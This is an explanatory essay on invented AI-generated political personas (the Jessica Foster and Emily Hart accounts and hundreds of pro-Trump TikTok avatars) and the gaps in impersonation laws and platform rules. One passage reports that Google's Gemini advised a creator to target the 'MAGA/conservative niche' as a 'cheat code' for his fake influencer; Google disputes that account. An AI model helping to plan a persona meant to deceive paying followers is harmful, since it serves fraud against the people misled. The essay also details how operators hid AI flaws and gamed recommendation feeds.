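# Invented AI-generated political personas and the limits of rules against impersonation

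## What a synthetic political persona is and what impersonation rules protect

A synthetic persona is an invented person whose face, voice, name or life story somebody has created with AI tools and presented to an audience. In politics, a synthetic persona may appear in a campaign advertisement, read the news or comment online as an ordinary voter. One that runs a social media account and builds a following is an AI influencer. Impersonation, by contrast, means passing oneself off as a particular real person or organisation. Most of the rules that lawmakers have written about AI-made political video deal with impersonation. They protect real people, especially candidates, from appearing to say or do things they never said or did. An invented person copies nobody, so many of these rules do not apply, even when thousands of viewers believe the person is real.

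The word "deepfake" has a wide and a narrow sense, and the choice between them affects who gets protection. In the wide sense, a deepfake is any realistic image, audio or video that AI has made or altered. In the narrow sense, it must also show a real person. The narrow sense is older. According to *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), the word dates from the mid-2010s and at first meant synthetic pornography that impersonated people without their consent, but later came to cover generated media of every sort. Many of the scholarly definitions in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) still centre on replacing or imitating a real identity, though a few are broad enough to include synthetic heart recordings that stand in for patients' private data.

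In *Deepfake 2024*, the law professor Richard Painter (2023) deliberately limited the term "deepfake" to AI-made or AI-altered media in which "identifiable people" realistically appear to do or say things they did not. He excluded people who do not exist, such as a generic police officer who says a candidate is soft on crime. He granted that other AI-made material, such as a false report in the voice of an invented journalist, might be just as concerning, and left open whether anyone should regulate it.

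Wording like Painter's, which limits a rule to media depicting an actual, identifiable person, is called a real-person requirement here. Several US states have one in their election statutes. The main alternative is an AI-use disclaimer, a notice that the content comes from AI tools, which a rule can require regardless of who appears on screen. India took this route in February 2026. Its rules, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), require platforms to label "synthetically generated information" prominently and to embed a permanent marker of its origin.

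### The invented nurse and the cloned candidate

Suppose a video appears on social media shortly before an election. A woman in hospital scrubs gives her name, says she worked nights on the same ward for nineteen years, and names the candidate she says closed her hospital. The woman does not exist, and someone made the video by typing a description into a video generator and writing her lines.

A different video about the same candidate might feature a clone of the candidate's own voice instead of the nurse. The clone, which software built from old recordings, says, "I closed that hospital, and I'd do it again," though the candidate never said this.

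Both videos leave a viewer with much the same belief about the candidate. But the videos differ in how they affect the three parties who might have a complaint: the person depicted, the person accused and the audience.

With the cloned voice, the person depicted is also the person accused. The candidate has lost control of their voice and has to rebut a false confession, and voters have a false record of what the candidate said. Nearly any impersonation rule covers this case.

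The nurse video depicts no real person, so a rule that requires one does not apply. The candidate may still have the ordinary complaint of anyone who faces a false charge, but not if they did vote to close the hospital, since a campaign could have made the same charge in an honest leaflet. Viewers have a complaint even then. They thought a nurse who had lost her job was telling them about the vote, so they gave the charge the extra weight people give to a witness, but the nurse did not exist.

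Some real cases combine impersonation with invention. In October 2024 a man in an online video said "My name is Matthew Metro" and made a false allegation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic nominee for vice president, who had once taught at the speaker's supposed school. The real Matthew Metro, a private citizen living in Hawaii, did attend that school, but he said he had never met Walz, and the video dismayed him, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024). If the video's makers had invented the name too, it would probably have worked about as well on most viewers, and Metro would have had nothing to object to.

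### Four things that can be false about a speaker

The nurse's face and life story are false. Viewers also can't tell by looking at her who is behind the message or how many people are speaking, and they may be misled about both. A rival campaign or a foreign government might have created her, and she might be one of forty nurses from forty towns, all run by the same operator.

These falsehoods do not always occur together. Microsoft's September 2024 report *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* describes a video in which an on-screen actor falsely tied Kamala Harris to a hit-and-run accident. The actor was a real person, but the story was made up and the group behind the video hid its involvement. Microsoft calls the group Storm-1516, and news reports have identified it as a Kremlin-aligned troll farm. It spread the video through a days-old website posing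 as a local San Francisco news outlet.

A sockpuppet is an account with a false identity whose operator stays hidden, so a candidate who wants to sue over the nurse video must first find someone to sue. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that content creators and founders of AI start-ups in India limited their political work or turned jobs down for fear of legal trouble. Legal risk can deter local influencers and campaigns, who have public profiles to protect, but it does much less to deter anonymous operators and nothing to deter foreign ones.

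People can fake the number of speakers without inventing any faces. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million, of which nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported from an investigation by New York's attorney general. About 8.5 million came from a campaign paid for by the broadband industry, whose contractors fabricated responses under the names of real consumers without their consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million under fake names. Both sets of comments misrepresented the number of speakers, but only the industry's contractors used real people's names, and the attorney general reached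 agreements with three of those firms. Social media platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them.

*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates distortion of content, distortion of actors (false identity, purpose or autonomy) and distortion of processes (hidden coordination). A false face, a false biography and a hidden sponsor are all actor distortion, while the forty nurses involve process distortion as well. Whether the hospital really closed is a question of content. The paper treats covertness as a separate question. This matters for synthetic personas because an advertisement can announce that its nurse is an AI character. Her face and life story are still fictional, but a viewer who notices the announcement is not deceived about either.

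Impersonation rules apply only when someone has taken a real person's identity. Cloning a person's voice counts, and using a stolen name may too. If the face and biography belong to nobody, any remedy has to come from elsewhere, such as campaign finance law, fraud law or a platform's terms of service.

### Why the law protects real people and tolerates invented ones

Impersonation rules protect at least three interests. The first is reputation. The second is control over one's own likeness, which a person can lose even to a flattering fake. Denmark's government centred a 2025 proposal to amend its Copyright Act on this interest. According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), the amendment would be the first law against deepfakes to give individuals exclusive control of their physical features and voice as intellectual property. The third interest is that of voters, who need to know what candidates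 actually said because they will hold candidates to it.

Reputation and likeness belong to particular people, so the invented nurse has neither. Voters have a different interest, which can be harmed even when no real person has been copied. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) distinguishes moral harms from epistemic ones, which affect what people know or are in a position to know. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from this second kind of harm in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. "Democracy depends on the informed (not misinformed) consent of the governed," he wrote, and he expected counterfeit people to destroy the trust that this consent needs. In his comparison with money, the harm does not depend on copying a particular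 person, just as a forged banknote can make people doubt genuine notes without duplicating any one of them.

A ban as broad as Dennett's could cover a lot of legitimate invention. Novelists and film-makers invent people, and satirists both invent people and attribute invented words to real politicians. Painter, who wanted an official alert system for deepfakes, thought that a government warning about a misleading cartoon of the president would be excessive and perhaps unconstitutional. Audiences for fiction and satire generally know that the content is invented, which removes most of the concern. Disclosure does not resolve the case of people who need to hide.

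The nurse could instead be a real person who lost her job when the hospital closed and tells her story through a generated face and an assumed name because she fears her next employer. The face would still be false, but viewers would be right about what they relied on most, that a nurse from that hospital is speaking to them. A rule against invented faces would silence her along with the fraud. Malkamäki and colleagues distinguish concealing an identity, which can be necessary and legitimate, for instance under a totalitarian regime, from covert misrepresentation, in which the anonymous speaker pretends to be somebody they are not. This is a good distinction, but it leaves hard cases, because an assumed name is already a small pretence and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the nurse they are watching is real.

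### Three precursors

Influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, used invented personas before AI tools made such personas easy to create. In the best documented early example, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts from 2014 that posed as Americans. In a February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the Department of Justice alleged that staff had created hundreds of accounts and worked to turn "fictitious U.S. personas" into leaders of public opinion. By July 2016 more than eighty employees were on the American project. They worked in shifts to match US time zones and had lists of American holidays.

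The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes the labour involved. Leaked instructions from 2014 told each worker to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts at once. One former employee described writing "ordinary posts" about baking cakes or favourite music and occasionally adding a political one. Managers penalised workers for reusing old posts. English-language staff could earn about $1,000 a month.

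The charges treated stolen and invented identities differently. The Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* says that prosecutors charged the company and four individuals with aggravated identity theft for allegedly using the identities of real Americans. Because that crime requires a real victim, it did not cover the fictitious Americans the defendants had allegedly also used. Those came under a broader count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, on the theory that the defendants had kept federal agencies from enforcing the rules on disclosure of foreign involvement in politics.

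Martin Aspen, supposedly a Swiss security analyst at a firm named Typhoon Investigations, was the apparent author of a 64-page dossier on Hunter Biden's business in China that circulated in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich both promoted the dossier. The disinformation researcher Elise Thomas then found that neither Aspen nor the firm existed, as The Intercept's *Questions Mount About Controversial Hunter Biden-China Dossier* (2020) recounts. Aspen's profile picture was made with an AI face generator. According to NBC Boston, the only two pictures on his Facebook page, supposedly of his new house, came from Tripadvisor reviews, and the firm's logo came from a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation.

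Christopher Balding, an American academic who had posted the dossier, conceded that Aspen was "an entirely fictional individual". He defended the pseudonym, saying the real author had good reason to fear for their safety (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020). That may be true, but the author could have published anonymously. Inventing a Swiss analyst added credentials that no one had earned, which puts Aspen on the wrong side of the distinction that Malkamäki and colleagues draw.

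By late 2022, invented personas could appear in video as moving, talking people. *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published by the research company Graphika in February 2023, describes two videos from a pro-Chinese operation that Graphika calls Spamouflage. A male and a female news anchor presented them for "Wolf News", which was probably not a real company either. Graphika's analysts first took the anchors for paid actors, but a reverse image search found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos. In one, the man says, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar." Both were stock characters from Synthesia, a British company whose customers type a script and get back a video of a presenter reading it. Although the newsreaders were fictitious, their faces were not entirely invented, since Synthesia advertised avatars made from footage of real actors, as Hong Kong Free Press (2023) noted.

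Synthesia banned the customers behind Wolf News under its commercial terms, which excluded political content, according to Paul in *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*. Neither video passed 300 views. Wolf News belongs near the bottom of the Breakout Scale, which researchers sometimes use to grade influence operations from 1 (a message that stays inside one community) to 6 (a message that provokes a policy response or violence).

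### What AI changed

The most obvious change is the lower cost. A Synthesia subscription started at $30 a month and produced a video in minutes, whereas the Internet Research Agency had paid a person a monthly wage to write posts as a handful of invented characters. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because people still had to write the Wolf News scripts, which were full of grammatical mistakes, and run the fake accounts that promoted the videos.

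The more interesting change is in the persona's face. Aspen had only one portrait, so his Facebook page used pictures of a house. The Wolf News anchors could appear in any number of videos, but they also appeared in a freight broker's advertisement, which exposed them as synthetic. Newer generators let one operator keep a face that nobody else is using across many clips. AI influencers such as Jessica Foster, an invented Trump supporter, depend on this because it lets followers get to know them.

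The importance of volume is easy to overstate, because people could already produce text in bulk without generative AI. The Internet Research Agency's staff wrote 10.4 million tweets, and a teenager submitted 7.7 million comments to a federal regulator. Generative AI has made it cheap to create many speakers who each look and sound like a distinct person, which used to be expensive. It does not guarantee them an audience, though, and a human performer can still attract one. The hit-and-run video that Microsoft described used a hired actor and drew millions of views.

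## Two invented Trump supporters run for money

In the winter of 2025–26, two AI influencers presented as young blonde Trump supporters built audiences on Instagram. Jessica Foster was supposedly a US Army soldier, and Emily Hart a nurse in New York. Both accounts steered followers towards sites where they could pay for sexual or fetish images. Hart's creator has explained himself at length in interviews. Foster's operator has never come forward, so the best evidence of the motive is where the account's links led.

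### Jessica Foster

Foster's first video went up on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025. She sat beneath an American flag in a tight shirt, and the caption asked for a comment from every straight man who likes "a American army girl". Some coverage dates the account to 14 December, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) goes by the earlier video. More than fifty photos and videos followed, and in four months the account gained over a million followers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, a story by The Washington Post. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's slogan and the name of his movement.)

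The posts placed her in current events. They showed her meeting Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and the footballer Lionel Messi, and walking across a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran. Other posts showed her having pillow fights with other women soldiers, and many showed her feet. After the Post's reporters asked for comment, the account published a new picture of her aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz.

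The Army could find no record of her, and the account carried no AI label. Her jumbled insignia could have made her a staff sergeant or a one-star general, and her combat uniform had "Jessica" where the surname belongs. She also gave a speech to a "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. Diaz (2026) reports in *Post-truth and beyond* that military veterans and commenters on the conservative forum Free Republic spotted mistakes like these.

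Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a group that researches deepfakes, told the Post that Foster's closeness to power set her apart from the many other beautiful women online, real or AI-generated. He said newer generators can keep a character like her consistent and place her beside real public figures, so that she seems to take part in actual events.

The Instagram profile originally linked to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with people who make pornography, where an account called "jessicanextdoor" sold photographs of feet and collected tips. Diaz found that tips on a single post could exceed $100. OnlyFans later removed the account, and the Instagram profile then linked to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models and labels them "generated or enhanced". The Fanvue page drew more than 10,000 likes within days. Although the page carried that label, the operator asked subscribers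 in its bio to be patient about replies because she was "not a robot".

The OnlyFans pictures may not have been synthetic. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *Briefing*, their newsletter on digital deception, that when Silverman subscribed, he saw photographs that appeared to show a real woman with her face hidden. If she was real, a man who subscribed after following the generated face on Instagram was paying for pictures of someone else.

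### Emily Hart

Emily Hart's creator is a medical student in northern India who was 22 when he gave his interviews. He asked reporters to call him Sam to protect his career and his hopes of moving to the United States. He had already tried selling study notes and making YouTube clips. He told KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* that he then came across a blonde military woman on Instagram who posted pictures of herself with Trump, and that he wanted an account like hers. The description fits Foster, though he did not name her.

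Sam used Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to make the pictures and plan the business. His first character, an Indian woman, looked fake, and he thought Indian men were less willing to pay. He then listed some ways to make an American character more appealing, and Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche", according to a transcript he gave to WIRED magazine. Gemini replied that a generic "hot girl" would have a million competitors, whereas older conservative men in the US often had more disposable income and were more loyal. It called the niche a "cheat code", according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), which cites WIRED's report. Sam said Gemini also came up with the character's name and told him to give her a personality that people could connect with.

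Google disputed Sam's account of the exchange. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast, for its article *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*, that Gemini answers requests without conveying a particular set of beliefs, and that it "responded accordingly" when Sam asked how to reach people with specific political beliefs. This addresses a charge of political bias, but not the other possible charge, that Gemini helped to plan a deception. That charge is harder to prove from the quoted lines, because they concern whom to target, and an openly artificial character could have followed the same advice.

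Sam started posting in January 2026. He spent 30 to 50 minutes a day on the account and wrote captions against abortion and immigration that he did not believe. To hide the generator's mistakes, he used a red MAGA cap to cover the hair, which often came out wrong, and sunglasses to cover the eyes, even indoors at night. He also made clips that flashed a swimsuit picture for a split second. Viewers replayed the clips to catch it, and he thought Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality and promoted the clips.

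Within a month the account had more than 10,000 followers. Sam says individual clips got millions of views and that he made a few thousand dollars a month from Fanvue subscriptions and sales of T-shirts mocking Democrats. He made the explicit pictures for Fanvue with Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Most of the audience and income figures come from Sam, who had some reason to boast, but none of them is implausible.

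### Which rules ended the accounts

Instagram banned Emily Hart in February for "fraudulent" activity. Her Facebook page stayed up until about the time WIRED published its report on 21 April. Meta, which owns both platforms, also removed Foster's Instagram account soon after the Post's story. According to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, Meta confirmed that the account had broken its policies but did not say which.

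Meta does have a labelling rule that could have applied. It requires people to disclose photorealistic video or realistic audio that they have digitally created or altered, and Meta may penalise those who do not, according to a company statement in The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026). The rule plainly covered Foster's videos but not her photographs, because the duty as stated leaves out still images. Sam mostly used stills because his videos were less convincing. A fraud rule, by contrast, can apply to any medium, whether or not the face belongs to a real person.

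OnlyFans gave a clearer reason for removing Foster's account there. Its spokesperson told the Post that all creators must be verified human adults. About a week earlier, however, a spokesperson had told Silverman that the account belonged to a creator with verified ID. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Diaz's description of the rules suggests one possible explanation. A verified human must hold each account, and any AI-made content must resemble that person and carry an "#AI" tag. A verified woman could therefore have held the account and still broken the rules by advertising it with a face that was not hers. NDTV describes the reason for the removal simply as a failure to verify the creator.

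The OnlyFans rule is nearly the reverse of a real-person requirement. The invented nurse from the earlier example is lawful under a typical deepfake law because she depicts nobody, but OnlyFans would ban her for the same reason. KQED reports that the site lets creators use AI tools to edit pictures and manage messages but bans wholly "synthetic personas". Fanvue allows them but asks for a label. Foster's operator could therefore lose her OnlyFans page and open one on Fanvue with the same name and much the same bio.

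Nobody has reported that either account was removed for impersonation. That may be right for Emily Hart, although there is a question about her face. It is more surprising for Foster, whose pictures showed many real people.

### Borrowed faces and real presidents

Sam made Emily Hart's face by feeding a photograph of the actress Sydney Sweeney into an AI tool, according to ThePrint's description of posts by the WIRED reporter Ej Dickson. The Daily Beast names Jennifer Lawrence as a second inspiration. Whether Hart counts as an imitation of a real person depends on whether one considers the material used to make the picture or the picture itself.

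Sam used a real woman's likeness as input without asking her, but viewers may well not have recognised her in the output. Dickson, who had been studying these accounts for some time, told KQED that Hart looked "a little bit like Jennifer Lawrence" and did not mention Sweeney. No account of the case suggests that followers thought they were looking at either actress. Painter's definition of a deepfake, which refers to "identifiable people", depends on the output rather than the input, so Hart would probably fall outside it.

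A stronger resemblance would change the answer. *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes fake home cooks who promote recipes online, one of them a copy of the actress Emily Blunt. Viewers can recognise her face, so Blunt has a complaint whatever name the cook uses. There is no obvious line between her case and Hart's, and an operator who wants an attractive, vaguely familiar face has good reason to choose one that resembles a real person without clearly copying them.

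Some of the Foster images included real people. The Daily Beast reported that one showed Trump giving her red roses in the Oval Office on Valentine's Day. Foster herself depicts no real person, but the image realistically shows Trump doing something he did not do, so it would count as a deepfake even in the narrow sense. The harm to Trump is slight, since the scene is flattering or at worst silly. The image helped the operator a great deal, because appearing with the president made an invented soldier more credible.

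404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* describes other accounts that posted fake pictures of AI-made women in bed with LeBron James, Dwayne Johnson and Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The posts broke two of Instagram's policies because the men had not consented and the accounts did not disclose the use of AI.

Whether an account shows real people also seems to affect enforcement. When Silverman first sent Meta a set of AI influencers, the company removed those that had posted pictures with celebrities and left up many others that had no label. This suggests that an account showing only an invented woman was less likely to be removed. The pattern is inconsistent, though. He then sent ten more accounts with celebrity pictures, including Foster's, and nine of the ten were still online when he published on 13 March.

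### Who believed, and what they lost

Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 comments. Some said she was AI, but many more praised her looks or left heart emojis, and one user asked why she never replied. The verified account of a Brazilian transport official told her she was beautiful. The total doesn't show how many people were fooled, because someone can leave a heart emoji without believing she was real. Diaz thought that thousands of the comments were sincere and that her followers "didn't really care much" about the visible mistakes.

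The evidence about Emily Hart is more direct but just as mixed. Sam says that two or three people wrote to say they suspected she was AI-generated and would support her anyway, because she supported Trump. Dickson doubts that most of the men cared. But subscribers also asked whether she was real, then told her about their loneliness, their bad marriages or the death of a parent. They may have suspected the truth and preferred not to find out for certain. These accounts don't establish how many subscribers knew or cared, and Sam, the main source, had an interest in thinking that his customers didn't mind.

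Sam told WIRED that he did not feel he was "scamming people", and he has some grounds for this. Customers received the pictures they paid for, on a site that labels its AI models, and he says he told Fanvue subscribers that she was artificial. But by his own account he told them after they had paid to subscribe, as a warning before they spent "too much money". Subscribers also paid for conversation, and Fanvue has an AI feature that he could use to write the replies. He later told KQED that he came to feel bad about deceiving people for money, which is hard to reconcile with what he told WIRED.

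Sam's own methods also undercut the claim that fans did not care whether Emily Hart was real. If that were true, he would have lost nothing by labelling her as AI on Instagram, but he posted without a label and covered her eyes with sunglasses. He had also seen a liberal version of the character, with dyed red hair and a nose ring, fail because people recognised it as AI. He concluded that Trump supporters are "super dumb". One failed account can't support that, especially as Dickson found the liberal character less fully developed. The failure does suggest that an audience may leave when it recognises a fake, and that Sam knew this.

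Followers who never paid lost less, but they had no warning. Fast Company Middle East acknowledges that many of Hart's followers no doubt knew she was virtual, but says those who didn't had no chance to choose. This seems right, however many there were. Followers who were happy with an artificial woman would have lost nothing if she had been labeled as one.

The political effect is harder to judge. Hart's captions were opinions, and her being a nurse gave them no extra support, whereas the nurse in the earlier example was making a charge about her own hospital. A viewer who already wanted more deportations learned nothing false about immigration from Hart, but was misled into thinking that a young woman in New York held these views and was brave enough to post them. Mediaite's *Indian Man Made Enough Money for Med School After Tricking ‘Dumb’ Republicans* notes that angry comments from liberals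 pushed the posts to more people. Sam therefore gained from hostility between the two sides and had a reason to encourage it.

The subject of Foster's posts mattered more, because some of them appeared during a war. A cheerful soldier on the tarmac gives an impression of how the troops feel, but no real soldier had expressed that feeling. The journalist Kat Tenbarge, whom Diaz quotes, objected that the account glamorised and sexualised the US military. On the Iranian side, hundreds of similar AI-generated videos showed women soldiers and pilots cheering on the armed forces, although Iran bars women from combat roles.

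Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Post that the biggest risk was what such accounts could become. An anonymous operator who has gained a million followers by posting pictures of feet could later send them propaganda. No evidence has emerged that Foster's operator did this or had a political sponsor.

Other people have since used the character, however. NDTV reported that accounts with the same pictures appeared after Instagram removed the original. On 1 November 2026, two days before the US midterm elections, an X account for a soldier named "Anna Blackwell" posted that it was an honour to stand alongside President Trump. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the account seemed to be reusing Foster's images. According to X's information page, the account was created in July, had changed its username seven times and was based in Nigeria. A real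 woman whose photographs appeared there could have reported the account for impersonating her, but Foster's pictures showed no real person, and her operator could hardly complain of the theft without coming forward.

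## Hundreds of AI-generated Trump supporters and the platform rules they met

Followers could get to know Jessica Foster and Emily Hart as individual characters. Over the same months, hundreds of other AI-generated Trump supporters, made with far less care, appeared on TikTok. The New York Times began tracking the videos in January 2026 and by April had found at least 304 accounts posting them, according to its story as carried by The Star, *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). None of the accounts its reporters reviewed disclosed that the people in the videos were AI-generated. Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found nine on YouTube.

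In one video, a blonde woman with friends at a racetrack says, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." A brunette says the same thing at a stadium, and a redhead says it at a basketball court. All three captions read "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", including the missing space. Other avatars talked about abortion, the war in Iran or the singer Bad Bunny.

Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated these numbers. In October Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts on fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The researchers who spoke to the Times pointed to the comments under the pro-Trump videos, which suggested that many users took the avatars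 for real people.

Trump reposted at least one of them, a platinum blonde who made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor. Her account had more than 51,000 followers. She spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts, on 15 January, and with an American one by the next day. If she belonged to an influence operation, a president's repost would probably rate a 5 on the Breakout Scale, one step below the top. The Wolf News anchors were about as crude but never got 300 views.

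Each post probably cost $1 to $3 to make, according to Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, an advertising start-up that runs synthetic influencers from banks of smartphones. One account that the Times followed from early February had posted 37 videos. If all 304 accounts had posted that often, the total would be roughly $11,000 to $34,000, which would have covered a month's wages for 11 to 34 of the Internet Research Agency's English-language staff. Lakhani sells this kind of service, so he has a reason to make it sound cheap, and his estimate may leave out the cost of running the accounts, but one person could afford the operation even if it cost several times as much.

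### Spam or an influence operation

TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and told the Times that it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that the operators were spammers seeking engagement, and said it was removing the accounts.

The accounts were plainly linked. Clusters shared scripts, images, profile pictures and sound effects, and several accounts followed one another. The same characters appeared on different accounts, including a woman in a wheelchair wearing a purple top and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. At least thirteen bios contained the same garbled sentence about being Republican and proud. Most accounts claimed to be from a US state, but their captions were full of mistakes such as "presidont".

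All this is good evidence that a few people ran many accounts, or at least that many people worked from the same kit, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted. TikTok (2024) had already argued that fake accounts with visible links to each other are usually not part of a covert influence network, because such a network works harder to hide its connections. On that reasoning, the copied captions suggest spam. But some influence operations are careless. The pro-Chinese operation behind Wolf News also used ungrammatical scripts, and a reverse image search could trace its presenters' faces. TikTok may have had better evidence from data that outsiders can't see, such as where the operators registered the accounts, but the Times reported no such evidence from TikTok's statement.

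A stronger reason to suspect spam is that many of the videos asked for something other than a vote. *Fervent and fake*, a story in The Star by the news agency AFP, quotes an avatar in a MAGA hat who promises "a new follower from Texas" to anyone who declares their support for Trump in the comments. Another pro-Trump AI influencer, on Instagram, linked to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. Daniel Schiff, who co-directs GRAIL, told AFP that many of these operators were "using politics as a means rather than an end". He was talking about pro-Trump AI influencers in general, so his view supports TikTok's reading of the 304 accounts but doesn't prove it.

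Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, thought some operators might be changing their avatars slightly to target different audiences. In the account with 37 videos, the woman's appearance changed six times, and at one point her brown hair became blonde and her brown eyes blue. Either a propagandist or someone selling T-shirts might do that to find the face that works best.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, thought the accounts were meant to "give an illusion of a consensus". Someone who scrolls past forty invented Trump supporters gets the same inflated idea of how many supporters he has, whether the operator wants votes or followers. But the motive may affect how much the public learns afterwards. Meta, for example, publishes its findings about coordinated inauthentic behaviour whenever it can, while a platform can delete spam without telling anyone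 who was behind it.

The operators may have used AI for little beyond making the videos. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish centrally managed networks of synthetic personas from "swarms", in which AI agents keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to responses. They see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Forty accounts with the same typo look much more like a centrally managed network, since agents that wrote their own captions would presumably not all leave out the same space.

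### The operators and the accounts by election day

Nobody has publicly identified the operators. The Republican National Committee's communications director, Zach Parkinson, said the committee was not involved. Lakhani said Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached Doublespeed, which turns down campaign work, but that many other companies were accepting it. The accounts could therefore be the work of a hired contractor, but they could also be the work of a student in another country with a plan like Sam's.

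Some of the accounts had already disappeared when the Times published its story. YouTube said it was reviewing the channels on its platform and terminating those that broke its rules on spam and deceptive practices. Neither YouTube nor TikTok appears to have published a count since, so it isn't clear how many of the accounts were still up by the midterm elections on 3 November, or whether the operators opened new ones.

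Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar network on the left, and none seems to have come to light since. One reason might be that the Times set out to track pro-Trump videos. Anti-Trump AI accounts do exist, but the one AFP describes is a Facebook page that mocks the president by showing him in grubby clothes on a tricycle, and viewers are unlikely to mistake that for a fellow voter giving an opinion. Sam had tried a liberal version of Emily Hart and failed, though that was only one student's attempt. Democrats also approached Doublespeed, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the absence of a left-wing network.

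### One invented nurse under the platforms' rules

Platform rules cover more than most deepfake laws, and TikTok's come closest to banning the invented nurse outright. The Community Guidelines in force in April 2026, which appear in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), prohibited "pretending to be a fake person or organization" with "the goal of misleading people". This rule covers invented people, which is nearly the opposite of requiring that a deepfake depict a real person. TikTok had a similar rule before the current wave of avatars. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) banned presenting as someone who does not exist "with a demonstrated intent to mislead". The later version drops the word "demonstrated", which may make the rule a little easier to enforce.

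The nurse's operator gave her a name and a history of nineteen years on night shifts, presumably to make viewers think she was real, which would break this rule. A real nurse who hid behind a generated face could argue that she was trying to avoid being sacked, not to mislead anyone about the hospital, and the rule's wording leaves room for that argument. But she would have to convince a moderator, and it's hard to see how she could do that without revealing who she is.

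Content showing either woman would need a label, because TikTok required one on any content that uses AI to show "realistic-looking people or scenes", whether or not the people exist. If a creator left the label off, TikTok could remove the video, restrict it or add the label itself, depending on the potential harm. The guidelines changed on 24 September 2026, but creators still had to label realistic AI content, according to ConductAtlas' *coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*.

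A label would make it hard to accuse the operator of passing the invented nurse off as real, but it might not be enough. TikTok also banned AI-made content that misleads people about "a matter of public importance", even with a label. One of its examples was "A political endorsement or condemnation that never happened". Read literally, this covers the nurse, because no nurse ever condemned the candidate. But the neighbouring examples concern real public figures who appear to take positions they never took, and a moderator might well read this one the same way. If the candidate did close the hospital, a labelled nurse who says so seems to me closer to a cartoon than to a forgery, and TikTok allowed humour and art.

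Two of TikTok's other rules could apply to the nurse's video without anyone deciding whether she exists. If a campaign paid to promote the video, it would break TikTok's ban on paid political advertising, which applies "whether or not it's disclosed". And while TikTok is unsure whether a realistic video is AI-made, it can keep the video out of the For You feed, where most strangers would come across it, if the video could mislead people on a matter of public importance. This second rule could also reduce the audience of a real nurse who shows her own face, if her video looks suspicious.

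Meta's labelling rule also covers the nurse because she appears in photorealistic video, though it would not cover a still photograph of her. It is less clear whether Meta's identity rule covers her. *Inauthentic Behavior* prohibits using inauthentic accounts to deceive users about the "identity, or origin" of whoever the account represents. That describes the nurse, but Meta introduces the policy as a response to deception by "a network of inauthentic assets", and she has only one account. Meta might have to rely on another rule, as Instagram did when it banned Emily Hart for fraud.

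YouTube's *Impersonation policy* covers people who copy somebody else's channel, or who use "someone's AI-generated likeness or voice" to suggest that this person owns or has authorised the channel. It doesn't apply to the nurse, because she doesn't have a real person's likeness. YouTube says creators should disclose AI-made content, but that disclosure is "not a free pass to impersonate", so a labelled clone of the candidate's voice could still break the rule. The nurse's operator would need to disclose the AI, but would otherwise have to worry mainly about the policies on spam and deceptive practices.

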